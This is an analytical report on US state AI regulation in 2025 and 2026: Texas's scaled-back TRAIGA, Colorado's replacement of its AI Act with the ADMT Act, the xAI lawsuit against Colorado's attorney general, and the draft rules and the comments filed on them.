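Capriglione abandoned his original bill in March 2025 and filed HB 149 under the same name, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). Kim Miller compared the two in MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025). The new bill did not mention high-risk systems, and it dropped the impact assessments and the other main duties on private developers, deployers and distributors. It applied the bans on social scoring and on identifying people from biometric data only to government, and it removed the council's power to issue binding rules. It kept the regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules, almost unchanged.

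Gov. Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *Texas Signs Responsible AI Governance Act Into Law*, 2025). In MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025), Rieper wrote that the bill still barred private companies from developing or using AI to encourage self-harm or crime, produce child sexual abuse material, infringe constitutional rights or discriminate unlawfully. Only state agencies and health care providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI. Insurers and financial institutions follow their own industry's laws on discrimination. Only the state can enforce the act.

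Rieper attributed the retreat to industry complaints that HB 1709 was vague and too broad. A lawyer quoted in IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* suggested it may also have been meant to placate members of Congress, who were considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Rieper's explanation fits the dates better, because Capriglione filed the shorter bill about two months before the US House passed the moratorium.

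The ban on discrimination applies only to developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class" (quoted by the law firm Goodwin, 2025). A disparate impact alone does not prove that intent.

Suppose a trucking company in Dallas buys software that ranks résumés and marks down gaps in employment. The software passes 30 percent of the men who apply and 15 percent of the women, mainly because more of the women took time off to raise children. Nobody at the company planned this or noticed it. Under TRAIGA, the attorney general would probably lose, because the unequal pass rates are the only evidence. Under a law that covers unequal impact, the company could be liable even without a bad motive, unless it had a good enough business reason for penalizing gaps. Under Colorado's act, it would also have mattered whether the company had taken reasonable care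 to find the problem. If an email showed that a manager had bought the software to keep mothers out, the Texas case would be much stronger, and the pass rates could support it.

Older employment laws still apply to the trucking company, and Miller said the Texas approach relies on them. But she also noted that nobody has to check whether a system discriminates. An intent standard helps a company that never tests its software, because the company cannot easily intend a pattern it doesn't know about.

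### Whether Texas passed a "comprehensive" law

The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, welcomed TRAIGA in *Historic moment* (2025) as the first comprehensive AI law in a Republican state. GovTech's *Texas Gov. Signs Multiple AI Bills Despite Federal Moratorium* also called it a "comprehensive regulatory framework". According to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, still considered it excessive. But MultiState concluded in November that no state had enacted the high-risk model in 2025.

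Both descriptions can be right because they use different criteria. TRAIGA is comprehensive in its subjects. It applies to AI systems of every kind, in government and business, and combines several bans with a council and a sandbox. MultiState was looking for particular duties on companies. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed TRAIGA among broad mandates on developers, but found that none of the bills resembling Colorado's had become law and that Virginia's "came the closest".

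Counting HB 149 as a success for Kramer's January forecast would read the forecast too broadly. He had defined the group of bills by reasonable care, impact assessments and notice of consequential decisions, and HB 149 required none of these from private companies in general. It did succeed HB 1709, one of the bills he had in mind, and it became law and took effect within a year. It might also qualify under his looser 2024 definition.

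Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, agreed that no state had enacted a new standalone law on high-risk AI that year. They counted about two dozen such bills, 19 of which never got past introduction. But they also found that states were adopting similar rules by amending existing laws. Connecticut enacted SB 1295 just after SB 2 failed, and it covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on consumers.

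## Colorado's delays and its replacement law, 2025 to 2026

Less than a month after Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, he, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised in an open letter to revise it. A legislative task force reported on the options in February 2025, sorting the disputed points by how close its members were to agreement. Members remained firmly divided on some of the most important points, including the duty of care and the exemption for small companies.

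Rodriguez introduced a revision, SB 25-318, in late April, with little more than a week of the session left. It would have tied algorithmic discrimination more closely to violations of existing law and exempted more small companies, but still required deployers to write impact assessments. Weiser told a Senate committee on May 5 that the bill was "inadequate".

In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), Weiser suggested that deployers might at first only have to disclose that they used AI in consequential decisions. Developers would handle any impact assessments, and young startups with little revenue would be exempt. He also warned that supervising so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office. If legislators could not fix the law in the remaining days, he wanted them to delay it by a year.

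Weiser was probably right that many deployers could not have done the testing themselves. But a developer can test a tenant score only on the data it has, and a score that looks fair on that data may still work badly for the people who apply to a particular landlord in Denver.

Polis and Denver's mayor, along with three of Colorado's members of Congress, joined Weiser in asking for a delay until January 2027. The committee shelved SB 25-318 at Rodriguez's request, and the session ended with the act unchanged. Polis called legislators back in August, partly to deal with the AI act. They again could not agree on its substance and only moved its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

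In MultiState's November 2025 article on deployers, Rieper expected the negotiations to replace the "most onerous provisions on deployers" with stronger transparency requirements. Weiser had proposed a similar change in May, and Rieper's prediction turned out to be correct.

### The work group's proposal

A policy work group backed by Polis published a complete rewrite of the act on March 17, 2026. As Mayer Brown's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026) explained, the proposal dropped the requirements for impact assessments, risk-management programs and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. The remaining rules resembled those on automated decisions in state privacy laws more than the European Union's AI Act. The proposal would also have let companies avoid civil penalties for a violation by fixing it within 90 days.

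Rodriguez introduced the rewrite as SB 26-189 with two weeks left in the session. MultiState's *Colorado Lawmakers Advance Revised AI Law After Years of Debate* (2026) noted that the bill largely followed the work group's text. By then, the old act was also being challenged in court.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser in federal court on April 9. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) was aimed at the 2024 act, since nobody had yet introduced a replacement. It made four main arguments:

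- **Free speech:** The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force xAI to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views, especially on racial justice.
- **Interstate commerce:** The act protected Colorado residents wherever they were, so it regulated business done entirely outside the state.
- **Vagueness:** Terms such as "historical discrimination" had no adequate definition, and the attorney general could decide what they meant.
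- **Equal protection:** The act did not count differential treatment as discrimination if its purpose was to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

The free-speech argument seems overstated. The act allowed companies to use AI to increase diversity but did not require it, and its duties concerned decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. xAI anticipated the second point, arguing that Grok was a high-risk system because customers can use it to screen résumés and process mortgages. The equal-protection argument was stronger, because the act's exception for increasing diversity depended on a company's reason for treating groups differently.

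The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) described this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025. That order created an AI Litigation Task Force, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

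The department argued that deployers who had to watch for unequal results would adjust their systems until the differences disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance" (quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*). Some companies might well have done this, but a company could also have used reasonable care by removing a factor that hurt one group and predicted nothing useful, without giving anyone a score based on race or sex.

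Weiser did not contest the request to pause the case. He agreed not to enforce the old act or any replacement until he had finished writing rules, as Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* reported. A magistrate judge approved the parties' agreement on April 27 without ruling on xAI's claims.

Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. Weiser may not investigate or penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also covers any replacement law from the same session, and its wording is not limited to xAI. Because it protects violations based on when they occur, it seems to rule out penalizing them later.

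### The ADMT Act

Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reported that the bill had broad bipartisan support. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the ADMT Act, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. The table compares it with the 2024 act.

| Subject | Colorado AI Act | ADMT Act |
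|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Developers and deployers had to protect consumers from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination | No such duty; existing discrimination law still applies |
| Impact assessments | Required of deployers every year and after substantial modifications | Not required |
| Notice before the decision | Had to tell the consumer about the system and its purpose | Must say that the company uses such a system; a prominent posting or link is enough |
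| Explanation after an unfavorable decision | Main reasons, the system's part in the decision, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the system's role; more about the system and data on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect or materially inaccurate personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible, unless delay would harm the consumer | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
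| Test for AI influence | Output assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome | Output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; companies had a rebuttable presumption and an affirmative defense | Attorney general only; usually 60 days to cure a violation first |

The landlord in Denver will have far less to do. It no longer needs a risk program or a yearly check for discrimination. It can post a notice next to its application form, but it must write to each applicant it refuses because of the score. It must also keep records for three years, correct wrong data and offer a human review if that is commercially reasonable. The software maker still has to supply instructions, known limitations and the categories of training data, but does not have to report discrimination to the state.

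Some people gain protection, however. An applicant moving from Kansas now counts as a consumer, because the act includes anyone a company in the state evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado. A landlord with 12 employees has the same duties as a large one. But the act removes legal services from the list of consequential decisions. It also exempts most health care providers and health insurers from its main duties, except when they make employment decisions.

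The new test uses the phrase "materially influence", which Rieper had described as a lower threshold than Colorado's earlier test when it appeared in a Massachusetts bill. Mayer Brown reads Colorado's version as a higher threshold, and the definition supports that reading because an output must now affect the outcome, whereas before it only had to be capable of changing the decision. But the act lists scoring and ranking among the ways an output can affect the outcome, so the tenant score is probably still covered. The landlord has a better argument against coverage if its agent ignored the score.

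In another respect, the act is broader than the old one. It covers technology that uses computation to produce a score, prediction or recommendation from personal data, even if no one would call it AI. A simple points formula could qualify, although the act exempts calculators and ordinary spreadsheets that need human analysis.

The right to human review also became weaker in one way and stronger in another. A company can now refuse a review that costs too much, even if it is technically easy. But any reviewer must be trained, look at the primary evidence, have the authority to change the decision and not simply accept the system's output. The 2024 act did not spell out what a good review required.

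The ADMT Act settles one of the questions Rice and colleagues had raised about its predecessor. Complying with the act is not a defense against a discrimination claim. If a court finds discrimination under state law, it must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed to the discrimination. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended, marketed or agreed to.

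Contracts generally cannot shift this responsibility. For example, the act voids a clause in a software maker's standard contract that requires a landlord to pay any damages caused by the maker's own discriminatory design, provided the landlord used the software as intended. This protects small landlords, who have little chance of negotiating such a clause away.

Enforcement may be limited. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one full-time employee. Companies also get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general considers a fix possible. He can deny them this chance for knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030. These terms are stricter than the work group's, which allowed 90 days.

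### Confusion about June 30

Some reporters missed the change. On June 8, Tech Times reported in *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) that the country's first real AI enforcement deadline was 22 days away. Polis had signed the replacement more than three weeks earlier, and the court had barred enforcement since April.

Any confusion is partly due to the new act's wording, which repeals the old provisions on January 1, 2027, but does not separately postpone the June 30 date. Read literally, the new act could have left the old duties in effect for six months. But lawyers have generally treated the old act as replaced, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, called the old act "never implemented". With the court's order in place, the gap should make no practical difference.

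### The rules and the October hearing

The ADMT Act left important details to the attorney general. Weiser's office filed draft rules on August 11 and planned to revise them after a first round of comments, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office published the revision on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26.

The August draft restored some of what the legislature had cut. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reported that companies would have to give specific reasons for an unfavorable decision, and that a vague reference to "internal policies" would not be enough. The act requires only a description of the decision and the system's role in it. The draft would also bar human reviewers from using automated decision-making technology to help with a review, and require companies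 to finish reviews within 45 days.

The draft also offered two versions of the threshold for AI influence. One would have covered any output whose effect was more than trivial. The other could have exempted an output if independent factors had played a significantly larger role. The October revision adopted the second version, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported.

The Chamber still wanted many changes. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to a presumption that an output materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the outcome matched it. He argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently.

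That is a fair description of the risk, but the landlord can rebut the presumption. If the leasing agent wrote down at the time that she refused an applicant because of two recent evictions, the landlord has good evidence that the score did not decide the matter. It makes sense for the landlord to produce the evidence, because the applicant cannot know what the agent was thinking.

Crenshaw also asked the department to:

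- start the duties at least 12 months after it publishes the final rules, or offer a grace period or staged dates;
- exclude tools that apply fixed rules set by people, such as an automatic cutoff;
- let companies disclose categories of data sources, such as "public records", instead of naming each source;
- let companies keep the final score confidential and disclose the categories of data behind it.

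The request about fixed rules is hard to reconcile with the act, because software that rejects everyone with a credit score below 600 determines the outcome more completely than a recommendation does. As Crenshaw said, naming sources would burden companies that buy data through several intermediaries. But an applicant with someone else's eviction on her record needs to know which company supplied it, and the description "public records" would not identify that company.

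EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay pressed for stricter rules. They welcomed the rules as a positive step but warned that many of them would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". Under the threshold adopted in October, for example, a company could say that its own judgment had played a much larger role than the software, which is why the presumption Crenshaw wanted to weaken is important.

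The attorney general appears not to have issued any final rules by early December 2026, although the act requires the office to adopt rules by January 1. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) suggested that the law would take effect on that date only if the rules were complete, but the act contains no such condition.

The enforcement pause also still seems to be in effect. As of November 16, the court docket showed no motion for an injunction and no change to the April order. If the state had adopted its rules on December 15, for example, xAI would have had until January 12 to file its motion. If the court then ruled on March 31, the state could not enforce the law against companies for violations through April 14.

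This gives companies some of the extra time the Chamber requested, but no fixed date to plan around. Weiser's office also promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw complained that such a promise does not bind future decisions, a reasonable concern because Weiser's term ends in January 2027.

The new act may have weakened xAI's case. It drops the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the exception for diversity, the basis for xAI's equal-protection claim and much of its free-speech claim. xAI could still object to the required disclosures or to the law's reach beyond Colorado. The April order allows the company to amend its complaint.

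### Why Colorado retreated

According to MultiState's article on the rewrite, Colorado changed the law partly because businesses had called the old duties vague and onerous, and even supporters had accepted that important provisions needed work. MultiState also wrote that momentum for comprehensive AI laws had slowed after "White House pressure and legal challenges".

The first explanation fits Colorado better. Polis and Weiser were asking for major changes well before the December 2025 executive order. The work group had already dropped the main anti-discrimination duties when xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case after that. Federal pressure cannot explain why the retreat began, though it may have made it harder to defend the old act or revive parts of it.

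MultiState also said the rewrite replaced a "vague" standard of algorithmic discrimination with existing law, although the old definition already covered only unlawful treatment or impact. The old law was less clear about how much a company had to do to find and prevent such discrimination, and the legislature removed that duty.

Unlike Texas, Colorado kept notices, explanations and human review for private companies' decisions. Its law is also stricter in one way than California's new rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day. California's rules apply only when technology substantially replaces human judgment, so a business can avoid them, as Zweifel-Keegan explains, by having a person who understands the output analyze it and make the decision. Colorado's law may cover the software even if a person makes the final decision.

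### Connecticut's third attempt

Connecticut also passed a narrower law in 2026, the CART Act. Its first duties began on October 1, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Employers that give the official advance notice of mass layoffs must now disclose whether AI was involved.

MultiState counted Connecticut among the states that had scaled back their approach. The layoff rule's disclosure requirement is quite different from Maroney's original plan. Workers and the state may learn how often AI contributes to job losses, but the rule does not require an employer to check whether its software selects older workers for dismissal more often than younger ones.
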